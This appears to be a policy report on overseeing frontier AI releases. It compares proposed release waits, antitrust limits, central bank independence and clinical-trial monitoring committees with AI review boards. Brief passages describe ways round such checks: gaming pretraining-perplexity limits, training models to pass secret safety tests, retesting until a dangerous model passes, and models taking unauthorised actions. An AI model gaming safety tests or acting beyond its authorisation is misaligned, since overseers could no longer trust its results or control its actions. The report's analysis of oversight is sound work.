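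But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Limits at the frontier affect the leading companies first and give followers time to catch up. A company trying to capture its regulator would also normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for following it. Amodei would instead let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz he says that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued. Anthropic (2026) had taken the same position in June.

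Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei much as Sacks does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the man proposing it runs the company that is winning. His objection is an argument for an independent agency that sets the capability levels itself instead of adopting Anthropic's. Congress could adopt Amodei's five principles on those terms.

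It is uncertain whether Congress will pass legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. A bill would still need the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

### Rivals abroad

An American law cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model. If American developers wait 90 days before using each new generation of models to build the next, a rival abroad can use the time to catch up, and the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies.

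Amodei takes this seriously, since he rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down, chiefly controls on advanced chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten those controls. He also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, and welcomed their agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

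This works for one or two delays but becomes less convincing with each further one. A lead of several months would disappear after a few 90-day waits unless the chip controls slowed China by about as much. The plan therefore depends at least as much on export policy as on the American companies' willingness to wait. It would be sensible for the law to let the agency shorten the wait if a foreign rival caught up. That would bring back the exception for competitors that weakened Anthropic's own policy, but an agency with no product to sell would decide when to apply it.

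The EU can influence releases by American, Chinese and other foreign developers that want European customers, because it can keep their models off its market. It has much less influence over a model that a foreign company trains and uses only in its own country.

### Antitrust

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An agreement among AI developers to pause could look like a violation, even if the motive is good, and Alaga and Schuett name antitrust as a particular obstacle to their scheme. They suggest that a third party could ease some of the difficulty. In their version with a shared auditor, the auditor would tell each client about a failed test, so the companies would not have to notify one another directly.

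A statute would be safer still, because companies that pause when the law requires it are not conspiring. Developers that want a slowdown therefore have a good reason to ask Congress for a statute, apart from any wish to shape the rules.

Companies can try to act in parallel. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers individually adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Companies that each adopt a published limit may face less legal risk than companies that sign an agreement, although a regulator could still ask what they said to one another beforehand.

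Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its figures, which developers rarely share. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable in that stage.

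Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would appear weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text worse. They would still welcome such a limit as part of a larger system, because it is at least a definite number.

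### Doubts about fixed delays

A fixed wait is simple to check and hard to argue with. It also slows development most when AI progress is fastest. A 90-day wait adds a quarter to the time needed to build a new generation if that takes a year. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, whereas Anthropic's 14 days would allow about 17.

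The objection to a 90-day wait is that it ends on schedule whether or not the model is safe. Researchers may need a week to understand one model and a year to understand another, and a company could spend the wait preparing its next training run. Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, because a separate agency could use the wait to examine the model and stop it if it was still unsafe at the end.

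Both that answer and De Mooy's proposed deadline depend on an agency having enough staff to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar deadline in another plan for federal testing. It suggested that government staff might be faster and more independent than private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

If the wait applies only to a "much stronger" model, developers could also avoid it by training a series of slightly stronger ones and using each to build the next. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

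## Independent central banks

Many governments let a central bank set interest rates because a government that promises low inflation has a motive to break the promise later. An AI developer might let a board decide on releases for much the same reason. Economists have studied this motive to break promises, and delegation as a remedy, for almost fifty years.

### Why a government breaks its promise

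*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described what economists now call time inconsistency, in which the best plan today stops being the best plan once other people have acted on it. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. People would stay away if they were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there. But they can see that protecting houses will be the sensible choice once the houses are standing, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the dams. This happens even if officials act sensibly at every point, because when they decide about the dams they have no reason to consider how expectations of that decision led people to build. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

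Inflation works similarly. When prices rise faster than people expected, wages that workers have already agreed to become cheaper for employers, who hire more. A government that wants more output is therefore tempted to create more inflation than people expect. Suppose it tries to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, k is the extra output the government wants, and λ is the weight it puts on output. Each percentage point of surprise inflation adds a point of output.

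The government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). People who understand the government's aims will expect the inflation it chooses, so π = πᵉ, which gives π = λk. Inflation is higher than anyone wants, and output is no higher than it would have been with no inflation.

With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, inflation is 2% and the government's loss is 12. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of only 8. But if people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government could cut its loss to 5.3 by breaking it and creating 1.3% inflation. People can work this out, so they don't believe the promise.

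Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983, reprinted 2019) uses the same reasoning to explain what governments actually do. A policymaker with discretion can surprise people with inflation occasionally but not systematically, and trying to do so leaves inflation too high.

### The conservative central banker

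Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. A banker with λ = 0.1 brings inflation down to 0.4%. Society's loss, measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to about 8.2, which is nearly as good as under a binding promise. A banker with these preferences has little wish to inflate, so doesn't have to resist temptation.

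The drawback is that the banker responds less to shocks. If a jump in oil prices cuts output, the policymaker can offset part of the fall by allowing more inflation. In this model, that share is λ/(1 + λ), which is a third for the government and an eleventh for the banker. A 3% shock therefore reduces output by 2% under the government and by 2.7% under the banker. With these numbers, the banker is still the better choice unless the typical shock (one standard deviation) exceeds 6.6% of output. Rogoff found that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing in a slump.

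In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum denied that this trade-off is necessary. The average rate of inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices, so a central bank could aim for zero inflation on average and still offset a third of every shock. It would only have to stop trying to raise output by k, which never works. This is a good argument, but it depends on the banker being sensible, and politicians may interfere. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), McCallum treated keeping inflation near a target as technically easy and political pressure as the likely obstacle.

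### Who stops the government from replacing the banker?

McCallum's relocation objection follows from the same numbers. Suppose the government appoints the conservative banker, and people expect inflation of 0.4% and agree their wages accordingly. The government could then reduce its loss by 1.7 by replacing the banker with someone who shared its own aims and would raise inflation to about 1.5%. If replacing the banker has no downside for the government, it will do so. People foresee this, so they expect 2% from the start, and the appointment achieves nothing.

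Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, agreed that delegation cannot make a promise credible if the government can revise it freely. He then added a reappointment cost, which the government incurs when it changes its choice of banker. This cost improved poor outcomes but made the best policy less credible.

Reputation can explain this apparent contradiction. In a later paper on reputation, Barro and Gordon showed that a government may keep its word because it fears losing the public's trust, though this fear is generally not enough to make it follow the ideal rule. In the example above, a government that loses the public's trust goes from zero inflation back to 2%, which leaves it worse off by 4 a year. If a well-protected banker would hold inflation at 0.4% even without that trust, losing it leaves the government worse off by only about 0.2 a year, so it has less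 reason to protect its reputation.

*Delegation of Monetary Policy*, a reply to the relocation objection, is more optimistic. In its model, the government announces an incentive scheme for the central bank and combines it with the scheme it actually puts in place. This makes zero inflation possible in some economies where it would otherwise be impossible, namely those that care relatively little about the future. Reputation works worst in those economies, so the result is useful if it holds outside the model, but somebody still has to make the government carry out the incentives.

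### The right price for an override

Delegation is useless if the government can override it without penalty, but Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that making overrides impossible goes too far. In her model, the government appoints a conservative banker but can dismiss the banker by accepting a penalty. The banker knows this and, in an extreme shock, gives way just enough to avoid dismissal.

The table applies her idea to the earlier numbers. The override cost of 5 is measured on the same scale as the government's loss. For simplicity, extreme shocks are assumed to be so rare that people still expect 0.4% inflation when the banker is protected.

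| Cost of overriding the banker | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation after a shock of 6% | Fall in output after that shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Infinite | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

In an ordinary year the government would gain 1.7 by overriding the banker, so a penalty of 5 deters it. After the 6% shock it would gain 9.5, which exceeds the penalty, so the banker has to compromise. Society gets low inflation in ordinary years and some help in a disaster. Lohmann found that this arrangement beats both a conservative banker who cannot be overridden and a banker who shares society's preferences.

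The result assumes that a government can precisely set the banker's preferences and how hard the banker is to override, which no government can do. Still, some countries have similar arrangements. The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in an extreme economic emergency, and New Zealand's government can override its central bank in a crisis.

In a later article, Lohmann argued that the penalty for defying an institution depends largely on an audience that notices the government's defiance and punishes it. Some acts of defiance destroy an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or don't matter enough to anyone to prompt objections. Responses also varied at OpenAI, where the staff's revolt in 2023 overturned the board's decision in days, but Microsoft apparently suffered no penalty for testing GPT-4 in India without the safety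 board's approval.

### Do independent central banks lower inflation?

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation but did not clearly differ in growth or unemployment. Rogoff's theory implies that output should be less stable under conservative central bankers. The apparent absence of this effect fits McCallum's view that a central bank can keep inflation low and still respond to shocks, although the shocks may also have been too small for the effect to show up.

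Sixteen countries is a small sample, and independence is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* found no consistent definition in the literature. Researchers look at features such as how well the governing board is insulated from politics and whether the bank can refuse to finance the government's deficits. Measures based on statutes capture a bank's formal authority, but a governor under informal pressure from the finance minister may have much less authority in practice.

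The economist Adam Posen made a more fundamental criticism, arguing that countries with strong political support for low inflation, particularly from their financial industries, tend both to set up independent central banks and to have low inflation. The independence would then result from that support, and a country that copied the law without the support would gain little. Lohmann describes this as assuming that a government faces no political penalty for overriding its central bank, whereas Rogoff in effect assumes that the penalty is infinite.

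A correlation between countries cannot settle the argument. But Posen's explanation may still be compatible with delegation, because a public that hates inflation would also punish a government for attacking its central bank. The law may work by making such an attack easy for the public to recognize and oppose. If so, independence has an effect, but only where enough people would defend it.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

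President Trump, who has repeatedly called for lower interest rates, has spent more than a year trying to remove Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 he tried to fire her over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, which she denies. No previous president had tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113-year history, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (Rugaber, 2026).

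The law allows a president to fire a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The vote was five to four, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026). The court did not decide whether the allegation would be sufficient cause. It suggested in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond.

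Trump therefore set up a "committee of inquiry" in October, consisting of his top economic adviser and two of his other appointees. Cook has refused to appear before it. Her lawyer called it a façade for "a predetermined decision", ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that the White House has moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December. Both sides have asked a judge to pause the lawsuit in the meantime, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported in early November.

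So far, overriding the Fed has proved slow and difficult. Even if Trump succeeds, he will change only one of the 12 votes on interest rates. Choosing the Fed's chairman hasn't brought him lower rates either. Trump appointed Kevin Warsh earlier in 2026, and the Fed raised rates under him in September.

Pressure can influence governors even when no one is dismissed. The Justice Department also tried to investigate the previous chairman, Jerome Powell, over testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). Governors who have watched both cases may hesitate to vote against the president's wishes, and people outside the Fed would not be able to tell.

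On the day the Supreme Court kept Cook in office, it also overturned a 91-year-old precedent and held that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*. If Congress copied the Fed's structure for an AI regulator, a president could probably still fire the regulator's members at will unless the court extended the Fed's exception to them.

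### What carries over to AI

Rogoff's idea transfers fairly well to AI release decisions. A developer could offset the pressure to release by filling its review board with people who worry more about catastrophe than the public does. Such a board would also reject some models that would benefit the public, such as one that finds security flaws before attackers do, much as an inflation-averse central banker responds too weakly to a slump. This is a reason to choose cautious reviewers, but not ones who would refuse everything.

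Contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power make a later pause far more costly for a developer, much as houses on the flood plain made it costly to leave the plain unprotected. A reviewer who sees only the finished model comes in after the developer has made those commitments. This favours reviewing large training runs before they begin, while the developer has less to lose by waiting.

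However, a developer has a weaker motive to bind itself than a government does. In the inflation model, people anticipate the broken promise and the government gains nothing from it, so the government is better off if it cannot break the promise. A developer that breaks a safety promise does collect the revenue, and most of the added risk falls on other people. It may lose some trust among staff and customers, but it still has less reason than a government to choose a strong reviewer or leave one in place.

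Lohmann's solution is harder to apply to AI developers. It works because the government's ordinary temptation stays the same, so only a real emergency makes an override worth the penalty. If the extra output the government wanted doubled from 4 to 8, its gain from overriding the banker in a year with no shock would rise from 1.7 to 6.8, and a penalty of 5 would no longer deter it. An AI developer's temptation grows, as in the invented release example, so a profitable enough model could make an override worthwhile without an emergency.

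Central banks also face less competition than AI developers. A country with low inflation doesn't usually lose business to a neighbour with high inflation, whereas a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival. A central bank employs its own economists and sets interest rates, so it has far more real authority than a part-time board that depends on the developer's staff for evidence.

Central banks and AI review boards differ most in how quickly anyone can discover their mistakes. Governments publish inflation figures every month, and a central bank that has set interest rates too low can raise them at its next meeting. It earns a reputation because people can compare its record with its promises. Nobody can observe the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, and there may be no way to undo one. A board that wrongly approved ten models, each with an independent 2% chance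 of causing a disaster, would still have an 82% chance of seeing none. If it correctly refused all ten, it could never prove that it had prevented anything, and the developer could point to the lost revenue.

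## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Drug trials are a closer parallel to AI releases than interest rates are, because a company has to decide whether to continue with a product that may be hurting people. In many large trials, the company or other sponsor gives the early results to a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who advise it whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee usually works with stopping rules that the committee and sponsor accepted before any results came in, so such a trial combines a precommitment with a review body.

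*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2024) traces these committees to 1967, when advisers to the National Heart Institute recommended them for its trials. The advisers reasoned that someone had to monitor the results as they accumulated, and that the people running a trial could not be fully objective about them.

### Who sees the results

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. An independent statistician finds out who is in each group and prepares a report comparing the groups. The committee discusses the report in a closed session, which only its members and that statistician should attend. The sponsor can join an open session on topics such as recruitment and missing data, but it does not learn which group is doing better.

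A written charter sets out the meeting schedule, the data members will see and the recommendations they can make. The FDA wants it in place before the committee looks at any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Most reviews end with advice to continue as planned. Members can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients at special risk, warning participants or temporarily halting enrolment.

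The sponsor usually chooses the members of a data monitoring committee, sometimes through a steering committee. Members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people known to hold strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The FDA accepts that very strict rules on independence could exclude the researchers who know most about the subject.

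### Why early results need a stricter test

Even if a drug has no effect, a trial comparing two equal groups of patients will show one group doing better for a while by chance. A researcher who tests the difference once, at the usual 5% level, has a 5% chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If she tests it at four evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 13%.

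In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very strict and relax as the data build up. The table gives approximate values for four looks at the data in a trial that expects 400 heart attacks in total, with the overall chance of a false alarm held at 5%. The typical gap between the groups due to chance, called the standard error, is roughly the square root of the number of heart attacks so far, so it is 10 after the first 100.

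| Look | Heart attacks so far | Gap needed to stop, in standard errors | Chance of so large a gap if the drug does nothing | Split needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.05 | 0.005% | 70 to 30 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.86 | 0.4% | 120 to 80 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 170 to 130 |
| 4 (final) | 400 | 2.02 | 4.3% | 220 to 180 |

At every look, one group must have about 40 more heart attacks than the other to cross the limit. That means a split of about 70 to 30 among the first 100 heart attacks, but only about 220 to 180 among 400. An ordinary 5% test would have stopped the trial at the first look with a split of only 60 to 40. The final limit is close to the usual 5%, so a sponsor gives up very little by agreeing to the earlier looks.

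Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The FDA considers this appropriate in most cases, but notes that a committee may want stronger evidence of a side effect if the drug also seems to be working.

### Why sponsors follow advice they could refuse

The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial. US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which researchers may treat patients without their consent. The FDA's 2024 guidance is still a draft, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a commentary from Advarra, a company that serves drug sponsors. The FDA's 2006 guidance therefore still stands. But the draft describes reporting duties that binding regulations already impose, and these make safety advice hard to hide.

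If a committee recommends a change to the trial because of serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the harm. If it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm, it must tell the FDA and the trial's investigators. The FDA also asks the sponsor to report every other safety recommendation, and can request the committee's records after the trial. The ethics boards that approved the trial must also be told of significant new information, and they can withdraw their approval.

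A sponsor that continued a trial despite a safety warning would later need the same agency's approval to sell the drug. The sponsor could lose the drug's entire value and face lawsuits from injured patients. Overriding a warning therefore costs more when the drug is more valuable, whereas the cost in the invented AI example is fixed.

The sponsor would also be rejecting the advice without having seen most of the evidence, which blinding deliberately withholds. This gives the committee a great deal of authority in practice, even without a veto. Blinding serves the sponsor's own interests, because regulators would have less reason to believe the findings if the company could watch the results and adjust the trial to favour its drug.

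### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s many doctors believed that hormones prescribed for menopause would also protect women's hearts. The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus to either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, as *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* describes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored the trial and planned to follow the women for an average of 8.5 years.

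The protocol named coronary heart disease as the main measure of benefit and breast cancer as the main measure of harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*. The investigators also combined the most important diseases and deaths into a "global index" so the monitoring board could judge whether the women were better or worse off overall.

In 2000 and again in 2001, the board recommended telling participants that the hormones probably did not protect the heart, but that the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain (*Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* recounts both warnings). At the tenth interim analysis, in May 2002, the breast cancer result crossed its limit. The investigators reported in the medical journal JAMA that the result was 3.19 standard errors, compared with a limit of 2.32, on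 a test that gave more weight to later cancers. The global index also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping the trial, which ended in July after an average of 5.6 years.

The first published results, from an average of 5.2 years, were as follows.

| Outcome | Cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones | Cases a year per 10,000 women on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 |
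| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 16 | 8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |

These differences are small for any one woman, and the death rates were almost the same. But the women were taking the pills to prevent disease, and the pills caused more disease than they prevented. The global index showed 19 more serious events a year per 10,000 women on hormones. At that rate, running the trial to its planned end would have caused nearly 50 more serious events among the participants.

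Researchers still argue about how widely the results apply. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most participants started treatment long after menopause, and that younger women may face different risks. This matters for prescribing, but it gives little reason to have kept the trial's participants on the pills.

The NIH had no product to sell, which made the board's advice easier to accept. In 2004 it also stopped a sister trial of oestrogen alone because of strokes and a lack of benefit to the heart. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors* attributes that decision to the NIH and the earlier one to the board's recommendation. A sponsor that keeps the final say can therefore use it to be cautious.

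### VIGOR

The drug company Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, as a painkiller that would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial, which ran from January 1999 to March 2000, compared rofecoxib with naproxen, one of the older drugs, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The patients on rofecoxib took twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The trial had no placebo group, according to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005).

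The monitoring board knew about the heart problems while patients were still taking the drug. National Public Radio (NPR) reported that by 1 November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which would have exceeded even the strict limit for the second look in the table above. The board met again in December and decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial.

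The monitoring committee's members later told NPR that they could not tell whether rofecoxib was harming patients' hearts, naproxen was protecting them by preventing clots, or both. The blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes this reply. In the final data, 45 patients on rofecoxib had confirmed clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes, against 19 on naproxen. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 58% of these events, far more than aspirin usually does. But with so few events, the true figure could have been as low as 28%, which is easier to believe.

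The board's uncertainty was therefore real, but it mattered less to the patients in the trial, because under either explanation those on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen. They were also having fewer serious stomach problems, so it was not obvious that the trial should stop.

The board apparently had no agreed limit to help it decide. Merck normally pooled heart and clotting events from many rofecoxib trials, and it analysed VIGOR's separately only because the board asked. In a reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Merck described the board's members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. That was a sensible choice for a trial about arthritis patients' stomachs, but Merck mentioned no cardiologist who could have advised on what turned out to be a danger to the heart.

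Accounts differ on how the board handled that separate analysis. According to NPR, Merck at first wanted to wait, but the board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, insisted on going ahead. Merck then proposed counting only the heart problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. The published article therefore left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib. (There were four on naproxen.) Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, however, said in Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression* that the board had set the cut-off date. Merck says it sent the later events to the FDA in October 2000.

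The board was also less independent than it should have been. NPR found that:

- Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman.
- Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, while some patients were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for $5,000 a day, or $60,000 over two years.
- Another member, David Bjorkman, had given paid talks for Merck in the summer of 1999, although he first told NPR that he had not.
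- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private discussions, and wrote the minutes.

Weinblatt said that he had used his independent judgement and that the board had finished its work before he signed the contract. A lawyer for Merck denied that the employee's presence had inhibited discussion. NPR found no proof that money changed the decision, and an unpaid board might have been just as unsure about naproxen. The employee's presence is harder to excuse, because it let the sponsor see evidence meant only for the board. The FDA's draft guidance advises against both such financial ties and having a sponsor's employee in the closed session.

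In 2004 a different trial settled the question by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, so Merck could no longer credit the difference to naproxen. Merck was testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps, and the trial's board recommended stopping because of heart problems and strokes. Merck withdrew rofecoxib from sale on 30 September (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). The drug had earned about $2.5bn the year before, so this case is better evidence than the Women's Health Initiative that a commercial sponsor will act on unwelcome advice.

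### What AI developers could copy

An AI developer's own staff usually see the test results first, and reviewers such as OpenAI's committee depend on what the company passes on. A developer could be blinded to some of the tests, though not to the model itself, because its engineers work with it every day. An outside group could keep a set of tests secret, run them at fixed points in training, and report the results to the review body before reporting them to management. Keeping the tests secret would also prevent staff from training the model to pass them.

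A charter and a fixed schedule would be easy to adopt. A committee that met every few months during development and usually approved the work would make stopping a normal agenda item instead of an emergency. Agreeing on the procedure in advance also protects the evidence. Nissen criticised how researchers ended ADAPT, another painkiller trial, because stopping it early left data that nobody could interpret reliably.

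Drug researchers who check trial results too often may stop a harmless trial, whereas an AI developer that tests too often may release a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on each attempt. If the developer retests it after changes that don't help, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A review body should therefore see every attempt and require a stronger result from a model that has already failed.

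AI developers would find it much harder to copy clinical trials' agreement on what to measure. The board of the Women's Health Initiative could count cancers and compare the number with that in a placebo group, whereas AI developers have only indirect tests, and outsiders often dispute what the results mean. VIGOR's board had trouble even with heart attacks, which are easy to count, because nobody had set a limit beforehand.

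A real trial could measure some of the smaller harms. A developer could randomly assign its internal coding tasks to a new model or the previous one, and let a committee withdraw the new model if it took unauthorised actions significantly more often. Such a trial would reveal little about rare disasters, but it would replace part of the argument about test scores with a comparison that both sides had accepted in advance.

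An AI developer could copy a data monitoring committee's closed sessions, charter and statistical limits, but it cannot create a regulator with the FDA's authority. The developer could still ignore its committee's advice, because in most places it needs nobody's permission to sell the model.

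## Which features made review bodies matter

Most AI review bodies have no regulator like the FDA behind them, so more depends on their own design. The table compares the six AI cases with central banks and clinical trials.

| Case | What triggers review | If the body is silent | Who holds the information | Who appoints and removes members | Who can override, and at what cost | Training and internal use | Decisions published? | Did it change a decision? |
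|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause rule, 2023–26 | Anthropic finds that a model crossed a threshold | No separate body | Anthropic's staff | No members | Management and board, by rewriting it; a year's work, some lost trust | Both covered | Policy and changes, yes | Probably: better safeguards, but no known pause |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A safety case that rests on rivals' risks; otherwise the trustees' own request | Release goes ahead, except in that one case | Anthropic's staff | Trustees choose their successors | Probably founders and employees together; a public fight over the mission | Only through the directors it elects | No | Not known |
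| OpenAI's boards before 2024 | Staff submit a model; directors act on what they hear | Microsoft went ahead in India | Staff and the chief executive | Presumably the two companies (safety board); the directors themselves | Microsoft, at no known cost; staff, by threatening to leave | Safety board: releases only | No | Altman's dismissal, for five days; no known release |
| OpenAI's safety committee | A major release | Release appears to wait | OpenAI's staff and managers | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, at the risk of legal action by two states | In its remit, but no fixed review | No | Yes: two formal requests for delay |
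| US government, 2026 | A classified test, or officials' concern | Developer may release on paper; OpenAI waited | Developers and government testers | The president | Developers, at the risk of prosecution; officials can relent freely | Reported limits on staff use, shortly before launch | Mostly not | Yes: one withdrawal, one delay |
| State and EU laws | A breach or incident; the EU can also inspect | Release goes ahead | Developers; Illinois auditors from 2028 | Governments | Developers, for a fine; the EU can also restrict sales | Depends largely on the developer's framework | Frameworks, yes; inquiries, mostly not | None known |
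| Central banks | A regular meeting | Interest rates stay put | The bank's own economists | The government, with limits on removal | The government, through a slow public fight | Not applicable | Yes | Yes: the Fed raised rates against the president's wishes |
| Trial committees | A schedule and agreed limits | Trial continues | A separate statistician; the sponsor is blinded | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor, at the risk of lawsuits and losing approval | Yes, since the drug is still on trial | Regulators can see them | Yes: several stopped trials |

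### What went with changed decisions

There is good evidence that four of these reviewers changed decisions: OpenAI's committee, the US government, central banks and trial committees. Each had a regular occasion to act or could create one, and anyone who ignored them risked action by a court, regulator or prosecutor. Anthropic's Trust has no such occasion for most releases. The state laws carry penalties, but officials normally act after the model is released.

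Whether work proceeds or stops by default matters less than one might expect. A trial continues unless its committee objects, but committees have been able to stop trials because they meet on a schedule and see results the sponsor has not seen. Requiring approval to proceed is more useful when the body depends on the developer for its evidence, as OpenAI's committee does.

Independent appointment also seems to matter less than protection after appointment. Sponsors usually pick the members of trial committees, and presidents nominate Fed governors, yet both groups have a better record than Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. Because a president cannot easily fire Fed governors, they can make decisions the president dislikes with less fear of losing their jobs.

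A review body can seemingly have an effect without publishing its work, since OpenAI's secretive committee has delayed models. But outsiders know about those delays only because the committee's chair had to answer questions in court.

The influence of review bodies is least evident in training and internal use. Every known case in which an AI review body changed how a model was handled involved a release or a product already on sale. As far as outsiders know, management made the decisions to pause training at OpenAI and to delay the next generation of models at Anthropic.

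Eight cases aren't enough to show which feature made review bodies matter, because the features tend to occur together. For example, OpenAI's committee has a final review, legal protection and managers who reportedly didn't push back, and any one of these might explain most of its success.

### Telling a changed decision from a coincidence

A delay that follows a review might have happened anyway. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 is the clearest AI example of a reviewer changing the outcome, because Anthropic had released the model three days earlier and publicly disagreed with the order to withdraw it. Kolter's two requests for delay are nearly as strong evidence, since a committee has little reason to request a delay that managers have already planned. But the managers might have found the same problems a week later.

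At the other extreme, no public account credits a review body with holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI delayed the model even though, as Jackson noted, users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and the company's annual developer event was about to begin. Managers evidently accept some losses without being forced to, so a delay that hurts the company does not by itself prove that a committee was responsible.

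The order of events can help show whether outside review influenced a decision. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If so, OpenAI made the decision before telling the government, although what happened in June may have made the company more careful.

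There is even less evidence about other delays. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open model for further safety testing. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) describes this as the company's decision. Kolter's committee already had the power to delay launches, so this may be one of the two delays he testified about, or he may have had no part in it.

The best evidence that a review body changed a decision would be a dated record of what management intended before the reviewers met. OpenAI's managers could file a planned release date and a list of safeguards, and the committee could then file its decision so that anyone could compare the two.

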